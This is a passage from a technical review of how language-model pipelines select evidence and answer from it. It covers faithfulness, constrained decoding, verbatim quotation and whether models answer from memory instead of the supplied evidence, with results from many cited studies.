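- A trace is *valid* if it is connected and every step is correct, meaning that i logically follows from s.

Creswell and Shanahan's system gets connectedness by design. Its fine-tuned selection model writes labels, such as "sent 4. We know that sent 2 and sent 1", and a program replaces them with the sentences they refer to, so the model can't invent a sentence when it only points at existing ones. On the science questions, made-up facts still appeared in about 1 percent of problems, which Creswell and Shanahan attribute to malformed output that a filter could catch. The model that wrote a proof and an answer in a single pass made up facts in 60 percent of the problems with distracting statements.

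Creswell and Shanahan say they cannot guarantee that the reasoning is correct, because a language model writes the inferences. If the selector picks two unrelated statements, the inference model may draw a nonsensical conclusion. The traces are guaranteed to be valid only on the condition that the inference model reasons correctly. With the right selections, the inference model produced the reference conclusion almost every time on ProofWriter. On the science questions, only 64 percent of its conclusions passed an automatic test of similarity to the reference, though that result is hard to interpret because the conclusions are freely worded.

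Validity is useful because a reader who knows nothing about the model can still check whether the conclusion follows from the sentences on the page. But a valid trace can be irrelevant to the question, as with "Pierre Curie's birthplace stands on the river Seine", which follows from facts 2 and 5. It can also contain unnecessary steps. In one of the traces that the value function scored highest, the system derives "the rabbit needs the rabbit" three times in a row before using it.

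A trace can also be valid without being faithful to the model's reasoning. An inference model that remembers the Vistula would write the same sentence as one that combines facts 1 and 4, and the trace would be equally valid. A trace can be faithful but invalid if the model reasons badly and the bad step appears in the record. Creswell and Shanahan guarantee a connected structure between model calls, while premise 5 concerns what happens inside each call.

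### An answer from memory

In the altered passage, fact 1 gives Marie Curie's birthplace as Paris. The selector correctly passes on facts 1 and 5, which point to the Seine, but the answering stage outputs "the Vistula" from memory.

The pipeline is still faithful in the information-flow sense, because the answering stage received only those two facts from the source. But it used neither fact and answered from the model's memory. The first conclusion is therefore false, and the faulty premise is premise 3.

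The mistake is easy to spot here because the answer contradicts the evidence. With the original passage, the same model would receive facts 1 and 4 and recite "the Vistula", and nobody could tell that it hadn't used them, because the selection would look like a good explanation. Creswell and Shanahan tested for this by swapping in the context of a different question, and their system, without search, still answered 9.4 percent of the science questions correctly.

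### A selector that has already decided

Suppose the source is a pair of search results that disagree. One ends "Marie Curie's birthplace stands on the Vistula" and the other ends "Marie Curie's birthplace stands on the Seine". The selector compares the two and passes on only the sentence about the Vistula. The answering stage has no other information about Curie and copies the river's name from that sentence.

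Premises 1 to 4 hold. The sentence is word for word from the source, and the answering stage had nothing else to go on and used only what the words say. The selection is the whole basis for its reply. But the selector decided which search result to believe, which was the question that mattered, and left no record of that decision. A user reading the selection wouldn't learn that the search results conflicted. This is a failure of premise 5 and of reasoning faithfulness.

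Jacovi and Goldberg use the term *dominant selector* for a selector that predicts the label itself and then selects evidence to match, leaving the second model to predict the label again from that evidence. In their fictional example, a review reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short", and the system wrongly labels it negative. The selector predicts a negative label from the word "Iran", which was correlated with negative labels in its training data, but it selects "disappointed" because it was trained on evidence that people had marked. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would flip the label. This doesn't violate the conditional-independence equation, which only compares sources that lead to the same selection, because the change would also alter the selection.

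This problem matters in practice when someone wants to dispute a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two systems that both label a long, mixed review of a book holder as positive. One selects only the word "nice", while the other selects enough of the review to serve as a summary. If the maker claims that the holder's sturdiness played no part in the verdict, nobody can check that claim from the word "nice". They argue that the summary, though it seems safer, guarantees nothing either, because its selector may also have reached the verdict before choosing the text.

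Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, show how to build such a system on purpose:

1. Train an ordinary, opaque classifier on whole reviews.
2. Have a selector pick the three most positive words in the review if that classifier's label is positive, and the three most negative words if it is negative.
3. Train a second classifier to reproduce the label from those three words.
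4. Train a single neural network to imitate steps 1 and 2 together, and use it as the selector.

The result looks like a normal two-part system with sensible selections, and the selected words do cause the final label. But the system is exactly as hard to understand as the opaque classifier from step 1, which made the actual decision. Zheng and colleagues compare the selection to the summary vector that an image classifier computes just before its last layer. The selection is easier to read only because it is made of words. The vector also contains everything the last layer needs, but nobody treats it as an explanation because nobody understands how the network arrived at it.

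One reply is that a selector can't always solve the problem before choosing evidence. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* about a related design, in which a model writes out its reasoning and then answers from that reasoning with the question removed. They accept that, in principle, the model could compute the answer at once and store it in the text. But it does only a fixed amount of computation for each word it reads, so on a hard problem it won't have the answer by the end of the question and has to work it out in the written steps. On long additions, their model at first listed the numbers with a wrong total, and after training it added them one at a time.

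This argument works well for long additions, but it is much weaker for questions about documents, where a current model can often find the answer while reading. It also works only if the computation happens in the writing itself. A selector that first reasons at length in private, as EviOmni does in its rationale, can reach an answer before it writes down any evidence.

### Evidence and answer in a single call

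Running a model twice takes longer than running it once, so a developer may ask the model to quote the evidence and then answer in a single response. On the Curie passage, the output might be facts 1 and 4 followed by "the Vistula". A two-call pipeline could produce the same text, but in the single call the whole passage is still in the model's input when it writes the answer. The model may have used only the evidence it quoted, but nothing in the design makes it do so, so the argument can no longer rely on premise 2.

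Chain of thought has the same weakness. Viteri and colleagues point out that a model can bypass its written reasoning as long as the question remains in view, so they remove the question before the model answers. Compared with otherwise similar training that left the question in place, this lowered accuracy by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points over five sets of problems, but the difference varied. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems was 57.1 percent with the question removed and 63.3 percent with it left in place. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the figures were 55.5 and 68.7 percent.

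Using *attention masking* within a single call doesn't restore premise 2. In this method, the program blocks the model's attention to the passage once the model has written its evidence, to try to limit the answer to the question and the evidence.

Masking the passage after the model has written its evidence may not remove the passage's influence on the answer. For every token, each layer of the network computes two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*, and stores them in the KV cache. When the model writes a later token, it uses these stored numbers rather than the words themselves. A token's key and value depend on everything the model could attend to when it processed that token. So if the model writes "Warsaw" in its evidence with all five facts in view, the key and value for "Warsaw" can also carry information from facts 2, 3 and 5. Once the passage is masked, the answer can't attend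 to it directly, but it can still attend to "Warsaw" and use any information stored there. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), a study of text held in this cache, notes the same limit, that blocking attention late leaves in place whatever the model had already computed.

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) measured how much removed text can still affect a model's answers. They trained models to break their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. The program then removes the block from the cache and keeps the summary, much as in evidence extraction with masking. They tested one 8-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. When the model ran normally, keeping the keys and values it had computed while writing each summary, its accuracy was 66.1 percent. When the program discarded these and recomputed them from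 the summary text without the block, accuracy fell to 50.8 percent, although the model produced its summaries by the same method.

Some of that drop may come from running the model in a way it had not been trained for. A second experiment gives clearer evidence. Kontonis and colleagues hid a random five-digit passcode in one block of reasoning and trained a small network to read the digits from the numbers the model had cached for its summaries. The text of that block's summary had nothing to do with the passcode, but the network got about 65 percent of the digits right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It got 27 percent right from the next summary, which the model processed after the block had been removed. From a summary written before the passcode appeared, it did no better than chance. A larger model gave similar results. The cached numbers for the summaries therefore carried information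 from the block that the summaries' words did not contain.

This is why, when Zhao and colleagues score EviOmni's evidence by itself, they delete the other text and rerun the model instead of masking attention. The evidence tokens then get new keys and values, computed from the question and the evidence alone, and the equation holds again.

Deleting the source text and starting over is equivalent to making a second call, since either way only the words of the selection pass to the next stage. A second message in the same conversation doesn't achieve this, because the source text is still in the history.

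## Whether the selected evidence comes from the source

Premise 1 requires that the selection come from the source text and add nothing to it. A selector that writes freely can pass on a sentence that isn't in the source. The conditional-independence equation can still hold when this happens, because it takes the selection as given. Developers can prevent this in several ways, the best of which almost never fail. These methods control only where the words come from, so a selection copied from the source can still mislead.

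### Why a selector invents facts

A language model has no separate copying operation, so when a prompt asks it to quote fact 4 of the Curie passage, it writes the sentence one token at a time, as it writes any other text. At each step it ranks its whole vocabulary, and the next word of the source usually ranks first. When another word ranks almost as high, the model can write that word instead and misquote the source.

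In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) traced a copying error in a model reproducing a long random key. The model wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" because the correct token scored slightly lower. They also asked three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles, code and random keys. On average, the models reproduced 51.9 percent of the passages exactly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, reproduced 56 percent of the contract passages exactly. Some of the failures were quotations that stopped too early or ran on too long, rather than altered words. Fine-tuning on the task raised the small models' average to 91.3 percent.

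Models also blend words from different places. *RA-MTR* (2025), a study of systems that find quotable passages in long documents, describes a case where Llama-3 changed "Sweet dews" to "Sweet dewdrops" when extracting a line from a George Herbert poem. "Sweet dewdrops" came from the text that accompanied the poem.

Models told to copy passages exactly don't always do so. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) gave a range of open models 186 Czech and Slovak claims, each with a relevant document. They instructed the models to output only supporting passages that appeared word for word in the document. The worst model, Mixtral, produced invalid output for 61.8 percent of the claims. Larger models generally did better, but Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters failed about as often as DeepSeek-R1 with 685 billion.

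A model can also invent a whole statement. In Creswell and Shanahan's tests, the model that wrote a proof and an answer in a single pass did this in 60 percent of the EntailmentBank problems with distracting statements and 10 percent of those without. Their own system, which selects statements by label, did so in 0 and 1 percent, respectively.

The same kind of one-pass model made up facts in at most 1 percent of the ProofWriter puzzles. This is likely because general knowledge doesn't help with a puzzle about whether the rabbit needs the mouse, whereas a model that can't find the statement it needs about runways or ice can easily write a plausible one.

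Invented facts can be true and don't necessarily lower accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone can miss them. When Creswell and Shanahan added search to their hybrid system, its accuracy on the science questions with distractors rose from 60.3 to 76.2 percent, but the share of problems with invented facts rose from 23 to 40 percent.

### Choosing from a list

The simplest remedy is to stop the selector from writing evidence. Creswell and colleagues first let their model generate its selections and found that it often made up facts, so they switched to scoring the statements already in the context. For each statement, the program computes how likely the model would be to write it next, given the prompt. It adds the highest-scoring statement to the prompt, then scores the rest again to pick the next one. On the Curie passage, a good model would score fact 1 highest and then, with fact 1 in the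 prompt, score fact 4 highest.

Selecting statements from the context by scoring them guarantees that each one appears there word for word. It requires a round of scoring for every pick, which takes a lot of computation for long documents, and it needs access to the model's probabilities. The developer also fixes the number of statements in advance. If that number is two, the program picks two statements even when only one, or none, is relevant.

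Selection by label takes less computation because the fine-tuned model writes only a few tokens, such as "sent 4", and a program looks up the sentence. The method works with any model that returns text. Impossible labels, such as "sent 9" in a passage of five facts, are easy to detect. A program that rejects malformed output can therefore guarantee that all selected evidence comes from the source, and would probably have removed the last 1 percent of invented facts in Creswell and Shanahan's system.

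The guarantee doesn't cover the choice of label. A selector that writes "sent 2" when it should have written "sent 1" passes on a genuine sentence about the wrong Curie. Labels also fix the unit of evidence before the selector reads the question, so if only one clause of a long sentence is useful, the selector still has to take the whole sentence.

### Allowing only words from the source

Constrained decoding lets a model quote passages of any length. While the model writes, the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero.

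In *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026) developed a version called Constrained Hybrid Decoding for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where staff must follow certified manuals exactly. The model writes freely until it produces an opening square bracket. Inside the bracket, it can only continue a passage from the retrieved documents or close the bracket. If it has written "[Marie Curie" while answering from the Curie passage, it can go on with "'s birthplace", from fact 1, or "won", from fact 3, but it can't write "was born in Warsaw", because no fact continues that way.

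Three small open models answered medical, general and aerospace questions. With the constraint, between 98.1 and 100 percent of the passages they quoted were in the source word for word. When the same models used the brackets without the constraint, the figure varied widely and fell as low as 37.1 percent for one model on a medical dataset. The few failures under the constraint seem to have happened because a model sometimes wrote the bracket and the next letter as a single token, such as "[S", so the program never switched the constraint on.

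The method slowed answers on long documents, from about 2 seconds to about 6 on that medical dataset. It had little effect on fluency, and its effect on correctness was uneven. Averaged over the datasets, the share of quotations that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 24.1 to 28.4 percent for one model but barely changed for another, from 32.8 to 32.6 percent.

A quotation such as "Paris" is also ambiguous, because the word occurs in both fact 2 and fact 5. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) solves this by having the model reproduce the entire input and insert tags around the passages it selects. At each step the program allows only the next piece of the input or a valid tag, so the position of every selected passage is known. This failed in 56 of 255,312 runs (0.022 percent), always because the model never finished its reasoning or its answer. Without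 the constraint, the model altered the text in 34.6 percent of runs with the same prompts.

However, the model has to write out the whole document. On long legal passages, without reasoning, this took 3.6 times as many tokens as listing the quotations. Both constrained methods also require control over the model's decoding, which developers don't have when they use a commercial model through an ordinary chat interface.

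Neither method specifies where a quotation should start and stop. When Zhang and colleagues applied a simple mask of this kind to their copying tasks, the average score was 51.6 percent with the mask and 51.9 percent without it. On the legal questions, the passages that Štulc and Drchal's models tagged averaged 138 characters, while the reference answers averaged 63.

### Checking quotations afterwards

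A developer who can't change the decoding can let the model quote freely, then have a program search the source for each quotation and discard any it can't find. This works with any model and guarantees that the remaining quotations are in the source.

Discarding passages that can't be found in the source loses some evidence. Štulc and Drchal tested a method in which the model lists each passage with a short stretch of the surrounding text, which a program uses to locate it. The program couldn't find 8.5 percent of the passages, and on the legal questions it missed 22.4 percent. The worst model that Jarolím and colleagues tested would have left most of the claims without valid evidence. They also warn that discarding invalid outputs could remove the harder cases and make a model look better than it is. A developer can recover some quotations by accepting near matches, but a near match may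 reverse the source's meaning by adding or dropping a "not".

### Verbatim, relevant and fair

All of these methods are meant to select *verbatim* evidence, meaning that its words appear in the source. Evidence is *relevant* if it helps to answer the question, and *fair* if it gives the same impression as the source. A selection can have any of these properties without the others, though people tend to assume that a genuine quotation has all three.

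For the question about the river, fact 3 of the Curie passage is verbatim but irrelevant. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" is relevant and fair but not verbatim. Now suppose the passage begins like this:

*Marie Curie's birthplace was Paris. So an old schoolbook claimed, confusing her with her husband. She was in fact born in Warsaw.*

The selector passes the first sentence and "Paris stands on the river Seine" to the answering stage, which replies "the Seine". Both sentences are word for word from the source and bear directly on the question. Label lookup, likelihood scoring, constrained decoding and a search of the source would all accept them. But anyone who read the second sentence would know that the first is wrong.

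A program can check whether evidence is verbatim, but relevance takes judgment, and people often disagree about it. In the study by Jarolím and colleagues, two people highlighted the evidence for each claim, and the overlap between their choices scored 48 out of 100. Two of the models agreed more closely with one of the annotators, scoring 55 and 56, but those scores cover only the claims for which the models produced valid output.

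Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a system that answers questions about research papers using only passages copied from them. They call it "hallucination-free", which is true in the sense that it can't make up text. Choosing the right passages was much harder than preventing made-up text. On 100 pairs of a query and a paper section, the best extractor, a small classifier with 150 million parameters, scored 53.6 out of 100 for overlap with the words that researchers had highlighted. The best large language model scored 48.7. The researchers also found the highlighting difficult. For one query about parsing algorithms, they highlighted a single sentence in a section of 4,700 characters and three quarters of another section.

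A quotation can contradict the claim it is meant to support. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical answers backed by verbatim quotations from medical guidelines, therefore uses a separate language model to judge whether each quotation supports its claim. The model receives the question, the claim and the quotation, is instructed to use no outside knowledge, and can return the verdict "contradicted".

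The clearest evidence on whether selected text represents its source fairly comes from research on news summaries. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) collected 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had made entirely of text copied from the articles. Human annotators found that 30.3 percent had at least one problem that could mislead a reader. Many of the problems involved words like "he" or "that" whose meaning depended on a sentence the system had left out. One article reported that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest and that they leave their trash behind, which is why an Indian army team planned a clean-up. A summary left out the trash, so the team seemed to be going because most climbers fail.

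Something similar could happen in the Curie passage if fact 4 were "It stands on the river Vistula" and the selector placed it after fact 2, about Pierre's birthplace. An inference model would then conclude that Paris stands on the Vistula. The trace would be connected in Creswell and Shanahan's sense, and the step would look correct to anyone who read only the selection.

The 30.3 percent figure doesn't carry over directly to question answering, because these systems were older and had no question to guide them. Pronouns and linking words are also fairly easy to spot. The harder cases are the 4.9 percent of summaries that misled readers in some other way, as the first sentence about the schoolbook would. The system that took the first three sentences of an article had the fewest problems overall, presumably because neighbouring sentences give each other context.

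If a selected sentence doesn't make sense alone, one remedy is to pass on the neighbouring sentences too, which makes the selection longer. Another is to rewrite the sentence so that it does. In *From Articles to Premises* (2026), which extracts evidence from fact-checking articles, a model points to a sentence by its letter and then writes a version with the missing names, numbers and dates filled in. This would turn "It stands on the river Vistula" into "Warsaw stands on the river Vistula". But the model generates the rewritten sentence freely, so it could mistakenly write "Paris" instead. Readers can use the letter to find the original sentence and check.

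### When the evidence is a summary

Extractors that condense retrieved passages into a short narrative, such as EviOmni, don't guarantee that their evidence appears verbatim in the source. None of the rewards that Zhao and colleagues used to train EviOmni measures whether the passages support the evidence. Suppose the passages mention Warsaw but not its river, and the extractor writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, on the Vistula" from memory. If the generator then correctly answers a question about the river, the extractor earns the same reward as if it had found the river in the text.

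A summary is also much harder to check. Its wording differs from the source's, so a program can't verify it by searching for a match. A person or another model has to judge whether the passages support it, and that judgment can be wrong. When one sentence combines facts from three passages, a reader can't tell which passage each part came from, or whether one part came from none of them.

Summaries have one advantage over quotations because they can keep a qualification that a copied sentence omits. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, although an old schoolbook says Paris" would represent the altered passage better than its first sentence does. But nothing in EviOmni's training specifically rewards mentioning the schoolbook, and the length reward discourages it.

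Some systems use summaries without treating them as evidence. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) describes a customer-support system that searches generated summary pages, each linked to the articles behind it. The system follows the links, quotes only the original articles, and checks the quotations in code. A bad summary can still lead it to the wrong article.

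## What the answering model already knows

Premise 3 requires that the answering stage be able to reach the answer only through the selected evidence. This was nearly true of small classifiers that labeled film reviews, but it is often false of a large language model answering a question about the world, because the model may have learned the answer in training.

A *parametric bypass* is an answer that comes from a model's parametric knowledge even though the system supplied evidence. With the altered Curie passage, the evidence supported "the Seine", but the model answered "the Vistula". With the original passage, the evidence and the model's memory support the same answer, so nobody can spot a bypass by reading the output.

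Researchers change the input and observe the effect on the answer. They can remove the evidence, replace it with evidence for another question, or edit it so that a different answer becomes correct. The simplest measurement is the *closed-book baseline*, the model's score when it is given the question without evidence.

### How the question lets memory in

In an extract-then-answer pipeline, the answering model receives the question, and a large model can probably answer the Curie question without the extracted facts. Designers can't easily leave the question out, because facts 1 and 4 alone don't indicate whether the answer should be a river, a city or a person.

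A selection-inference system can leave the question out of some calls. Creswell and Shanahan withhold it from the inference model and from the call in which their multiple-choice halter picks an answer. They write that the model therefore "cannot rely on knowledge embedded in its weights".

A system can return the right answer even when the last step of its trace doesn't follow from the selected facts. Suppose the selector mistakenly passes on "Marie Curie's birthplace was Warsaw" and "Paris stands on the river Seine". These facts don't establish which river Warsaw stands on. But they mention her birthplace and a river, which strongly hints at the question, and a model that already knows Warsaw is on the Vistula may write "Marie Curie's birthplace stands on the river Vistula".

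The halter can fill a gap in the same way. Suppose the newest inference is only that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, and the answer choices are the Vistula, the Seine, the Thames and the Danube. None matches the inference, but a model that has learned which river runs through Warsaw will pick the Vistula. The halter's earlier call, which decides whether to stop, should prevent this by outputting "No". But that call contains the question, so the same learned fact could lead the model to output "Yes", although the halter's training discourages this.

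Withholding the question from the answering model makes it harder for the model to ignore the selected evidence and answer from what it already knows. The selection or the answer choices would have to reveal what the user wants to know, and the model would have to recall the right fact without being asked for it. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

### Wrong passages and missing facts

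Creswell and Shanahan ran two such experiments. In the first, they paired each science question with the statements from a different question. In the second, they removed the facts from ProofWriter puzzles and left only the rules, so no valid proof was possible. They compared their system, run without search, with two others. One was the model that writes a proof and an answer in one pass, and the other was EntailmentWriter, an earlier proof-writing model that they extended to give answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

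| System | Science questions, right statements | Science questions, another question's statements | ProofWriter, complete | ProofWriter, rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-inference with halter | 72.4 | 9.4 | 78.3 | 29.5 |
| Proof and answer in one pass | 64.6 | 30.0 | 65.4 | 61.2 |
| EntailmentWriter with answer | 50.0 | 23.0 | 53.5 | 53.4 |

They conclude that their system depends on its context much more than the other two. The scores support a weaker conclusion, because their system could return "Unknown" while the other two always had to answer. The science questions are multiple choice, and with four choices a model that guesses will be right about 25 percent of the time. The other two models scored 30.0 and 23.0 percent, so they may have been guessing rather than remembering. Their system's 9.4 percent is just as hard to interpret, because a system that returned "Unknown"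 for 62 percent of the questions and guessed the rest would score about the same.

The random-context test shows that the selection-inference system usually fails to reach the right answer when its evidence is useless, which is what a user would want. But it doesn't show what the system does when its evidence is good, because a model may refuse to answer from an irrelevant passage and still rely on memory when the passage is about the right subject.

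In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) took 200 questions from each of four datasets and first asked three models each question with no documents. Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model, answered 150 of the 200 TriviaQA questions correctly. They then added a document that a search had returned for a different question. On the questions it could answer unaided, Gemma now got 1.7 percent right and declined to answer 97.6 percent. Someone who saw only the scores with these unrelated documents would think the model had almost no relevant knowledge.

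The base version of Gemma, which has not been trained to follow instructions, got 89.4 percent of these questions right with a random document. So instruction tuning seems to have taught the model to decline when a document is off the subject, even when it knows the answer. Other instruction-tuned models declined less. On the TriviaQA questions they could answer unaided, Llama 4 still got 38.8 percent right with a random document, and Qwen3-Next got 33.9 percent.

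The test with missing facts measures something other than knowledge from training, because ProofWriter's puzzles are about invented situations, such as whether a particular cat likes a particular tiger. A model can still use the wording of the remaining rules. In one puzzle, a rule says the dog is "not cold" if the cat likes the tiger and needs the dog. A model asked whether the dog is cold could find this rule and guess that its conditions hold. The guess would often be right, since Creswell and Shanahan used only puzzles in which the statement to be judged is provably true or provably false.

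Their own system may have used this shortcut too. It returned "Unknown" for 69.7 percent of the puzzles without facts and answered 29.5 percent correctly. If both figures cover the same puzzles, it answered 30.3 percent of them and about 97 percent of those answers were correct, whereas guessing would have got half right. One possible explanation is that the inference model, given a rule without the facts it needed, wrote down the rule's conclusion anyway. The selection would then accurately record the text the system used, but the reasoning step would be invalid.

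Removing the facts barely changed EntailmentWriter's scores, but this may not mean that the model ignores them. It got only 53.5 percent right with the facts, on questions where guessing gets 50, so it had very little accuracy to lose.

### Counting answers that needed no evidence

Comparing a system's score with its closed-book baseline gives a rough idea of how much of the score could come from memory. Zhao and colleagues report both for EviOmni. On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter model got 47.31 percent of the questions exactly right with no evidence and 64.76 percent with the extracted evidence. The evidence accounts for exactly the 17.45-point difference only if the model still gets every question right that it could answer without evidence. It may not, because evidence can mislead.

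Let *B* be the share of questions that the model gets right in both conditions. It can't be larger than the smaller of the two scores, so it is at most 47.31 percent. It also can't be too small, because the two scores add up to more than 100 percent and must overlap by at least the excess:

47.31 + 64.76 − 100 = 12.07

So *B* is between 12.07 and 47.31 percent of all questions. Dividing by 64.76 gives the share of the correct answers that the model could have given without evidence, which is between 19 and 73 percent. The same calculation gives different ranges for the other datasets:

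| Questions (7-billion-parameter model) | No evidence | Extracted evidence | Share of correct answers possible without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 47.31% | 64.76% | 19 to 73% |
| Natural Questions | 25.04% | 46.95% | 0 to 53% |
| HotpotQA | 17.95% | 28.02% | 0 to 64% |

The lower ends of these ranges are unlikely. The TriviaQA figure could be 19 percent only if the evidence made the model fail on three quarters of the questions it could answer alone. In Yeh and Li's experiments, three models given a relevant document kept between 89 and 94 percent of the TriviaQA answers they could give unaided. If EviOmni's generator kept 90 percent, it could have given about two thirds of its correct answers without evidence. This is only an illustration, since Yeh and Li used different models and documents.

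Memory matters much less on harder questions. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, the 1.5-billion-parameter model got 1.82 percent right without evidence and 18.00 percent right with it. At most about a tenth of its correct answers with evidence could have come from memory alone.

These ranges also rest on comparing two different models. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the generator to answer from the question alone, and another from the question and the retrieved passages. The 47.31 percent is therefore what a model can recall after fine-tuning to answer without passages, which may be more than the second copy could recall.

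Narrowing the ranges further requires a record of which questions each model got right in each condition, like the one Yeh and Li kept, because aggregate scores aren't enough. With one relevant document, Gemma got 90.4 percent right on the TriviaQA questions it already knew and 65.2 percent on the ones it didn't. If these rates hold for all 200 questions, about 81 percent of its correct answers were to questions it could answer unaided. The same calculation gives about 39 percent for PopQA, which asks about more obscure people and things.

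A per-question record shows how many answers could have come from memory, but not how many did. When Gemma knows the answer and has a document that contains it, the output could have come from either source. The document may only have made Gemma more confident in what it already knew. Yeh and Li found that models gave higher probability to their correct answers when they had a relevant document, although the difference was statistically significant in only 7 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

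High closed-book scores also weaken training that rewards correct answers, as EviOmni's does. If the model always answers a question correctly from memory, whatever evidence the extractor writes, every attempt gets the same answer reward. The attempts then differ only in their small rewards for length and format, so the extractor learns nothing from that question about which evidence is useful.

### Changing the answer in the source text

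Researchers can test whether a model follows the evidence or its memory by making the two disagree. A *counterfactual edit* does this by changing the source text so that it supports a different answer, as in the altered Curie passage.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, used this method to study how training affects a model's use of evidence. Their main dataset was QASPER, which has about 5,000 questions on research papers about language processing. For each test question, they changed the statement in the source paper that determines the answer, along with every other mention that depended on it. For example, they might replace one method's name with another, change an improvement of 4.2 points to 2.4, or reverse which of two systems did better. They left the question and the rest of the paper unchanged. Automatic checks and human reviewers confirmed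 that the edited paper supported only the new answer.

They then measured *original accuracy*, the share of correct answers on the unedited papers, and *counterfactual accuracy*, the share on the edited ones. They also measured the *bypass rate*, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly from the original paper for which the model gave the same answer after the edit had made it wrong.

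The training method was *on-policy distillation*, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. The student writes its own answer to a question about a document. The teacher, given the same question and document, assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student was a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was a version with 30 billion.

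Distillation raised original accuracy from 49.0 to 52.4 percent, but counterfactual accuracy fell from 44.5 to 39.2 percent and the bypass rate rose from 20.1 to 35.8 percent. A test on only unedited papers would have shown just the improvement. On PeerQA, a smaller set of questions taken from peer reviews, original accuracy rose by 2.1 points and counterfactual accuracy fell by 2.6.

Part of the rise in the bypass rate might come from how Xu and colleagues calculate it, since they count only the questions each model answered correctly, and that set differs between models. Counting over all questions removes this problem. The student answered correctly and then repeated its answer after the edit on about 10 percent of all questions before distillation and about 19 percent after it.

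When Xu and colleagues paraphrased the important statement without changing its meaning, distillation improved accuracy about as much as it did on the original papers, so the student was not just confused by altered text. When they deleted the statement, the student should have replied that the evidence was insufficient, but it did so only 22.0 percent of the time before distillation and 14.4 percent afterwards. In these tests they instructed the model to use only the supplied document and to abstain if the evidence was missing, so such instructions do not reliably prevent a model from bypassing the document.

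Repeating the old answer does not prove memory, because on a yes-or-no question a model that overlooks the edit has an even chance of giving the original answer. The best evidence for memory comes from a further comparison. Before any distillation, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the student preferred the original answer when it had no document, then divided the questions into four equal groups by the strength of that preference.

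| Preference for the original answer without a document | Bypass rate before distillation | After standard distillation | After training on paired documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | 12% | 17% | 14% |
| Second quarter | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Third quarter | 21% | 34% | 25% |
| Strongest quarter | 29% | 49% | 35% |

The more the student already favored an answer, the more likely it was to repeat it after the edit, and the more distillation increased that likelihood. In the quarter of cases where its preference was strongest, it repeated almost half of its original answers. The preference need not come from remembering the particular paper. A model might expect any paper on translation to use the most common measure of translation quality, and often be right. Either way, the answer comes from the model's expectations, so the distinction doesn't matter for an explanation. Xu and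 colleagues caution that the pattern doesn't identify a mechanism inside the model.

The study tested a single model that reads a whole document and answers, not a two-call pipeline. In a pipeline, the selector could leave out the edited sentence or replace it with its own version of the fact from memory, or the answering stage could ignore an edited sentence that the selector passed on correctly. Recording the selection along with the answer would show which stage lost the edit. The models were also small, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a larger model may behave differently. The result is still relevant to pipelines because an answering stage that gets the question and the evidence is in much the same position as Xu and colleagues' student. A developer who fine-tunes that stage for accuracy could make it rely less on the evidence.

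### Training on pairs of documents

Training on documents can teach a model to ignore them. Xu and colleagues give a short proof that a model that ignores documents can do as well on ordinary training data as one that reads them. Suppose each training question appears with only one document. For any model that reads the document and answers correctly, another model could give the same answers without using the documents and do equally well on every training example. In the Curie example, if the river question always comes with a passage about Warsaw, a model that has learned to say "the Vistula" whenever that question appears will score as well as one that reads the passage.

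Their remedy is to include each question twice, with two documents that support different answers. A model that ignores the documents must give the same answer both times, so it can be right at most half the time. They also add a penalty for preferring the wrong answer. Call the documents D₀ and D₁, and the answers they support A₀ and A₁. The penalty is

[m − s(A₀ | D₀) + s(A₁ | D₀)]₊ + [m − s(A₁ | D₁) + s(A₀ | D₁)]₊

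Here s, the score of an answer given a document, is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, and m is a margin set at 0.2. [ ]₊ means that a negative amount counts as zero. The penalty is zero only if each document makes its own answer score at least 0.2 higher than the other answer. If the model ignores the documents, any lead that "the Vistula" has over "the Seine" with the Warsaw passage is the same with the Paris passage, where it raises the penalty, so the total can't fall below 0.4.

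The next table compares this method with the other training methods that Xu and colleagues tried with the 4-billion-parameter student on QASPER. The last column is the share of claims in the model's answers that the document supported.

| Training | Original accuracy | Counterfactual accuracy | Bypass rate | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| On correct answers | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 67.5% |
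| On the teacher's written reasoning | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| Standard distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| Distillation with paired documents | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 65.4% |
| Distillation, teacher shown the important passage | 60.6% | 52.6% | 14.8% | 76.0% |

Training on paired documents undid much of the damage from distillation and kept most of the gain in accuracy. But the student still bypassed the evidence more often than it had before any training, when the rate was 20.1 percent.

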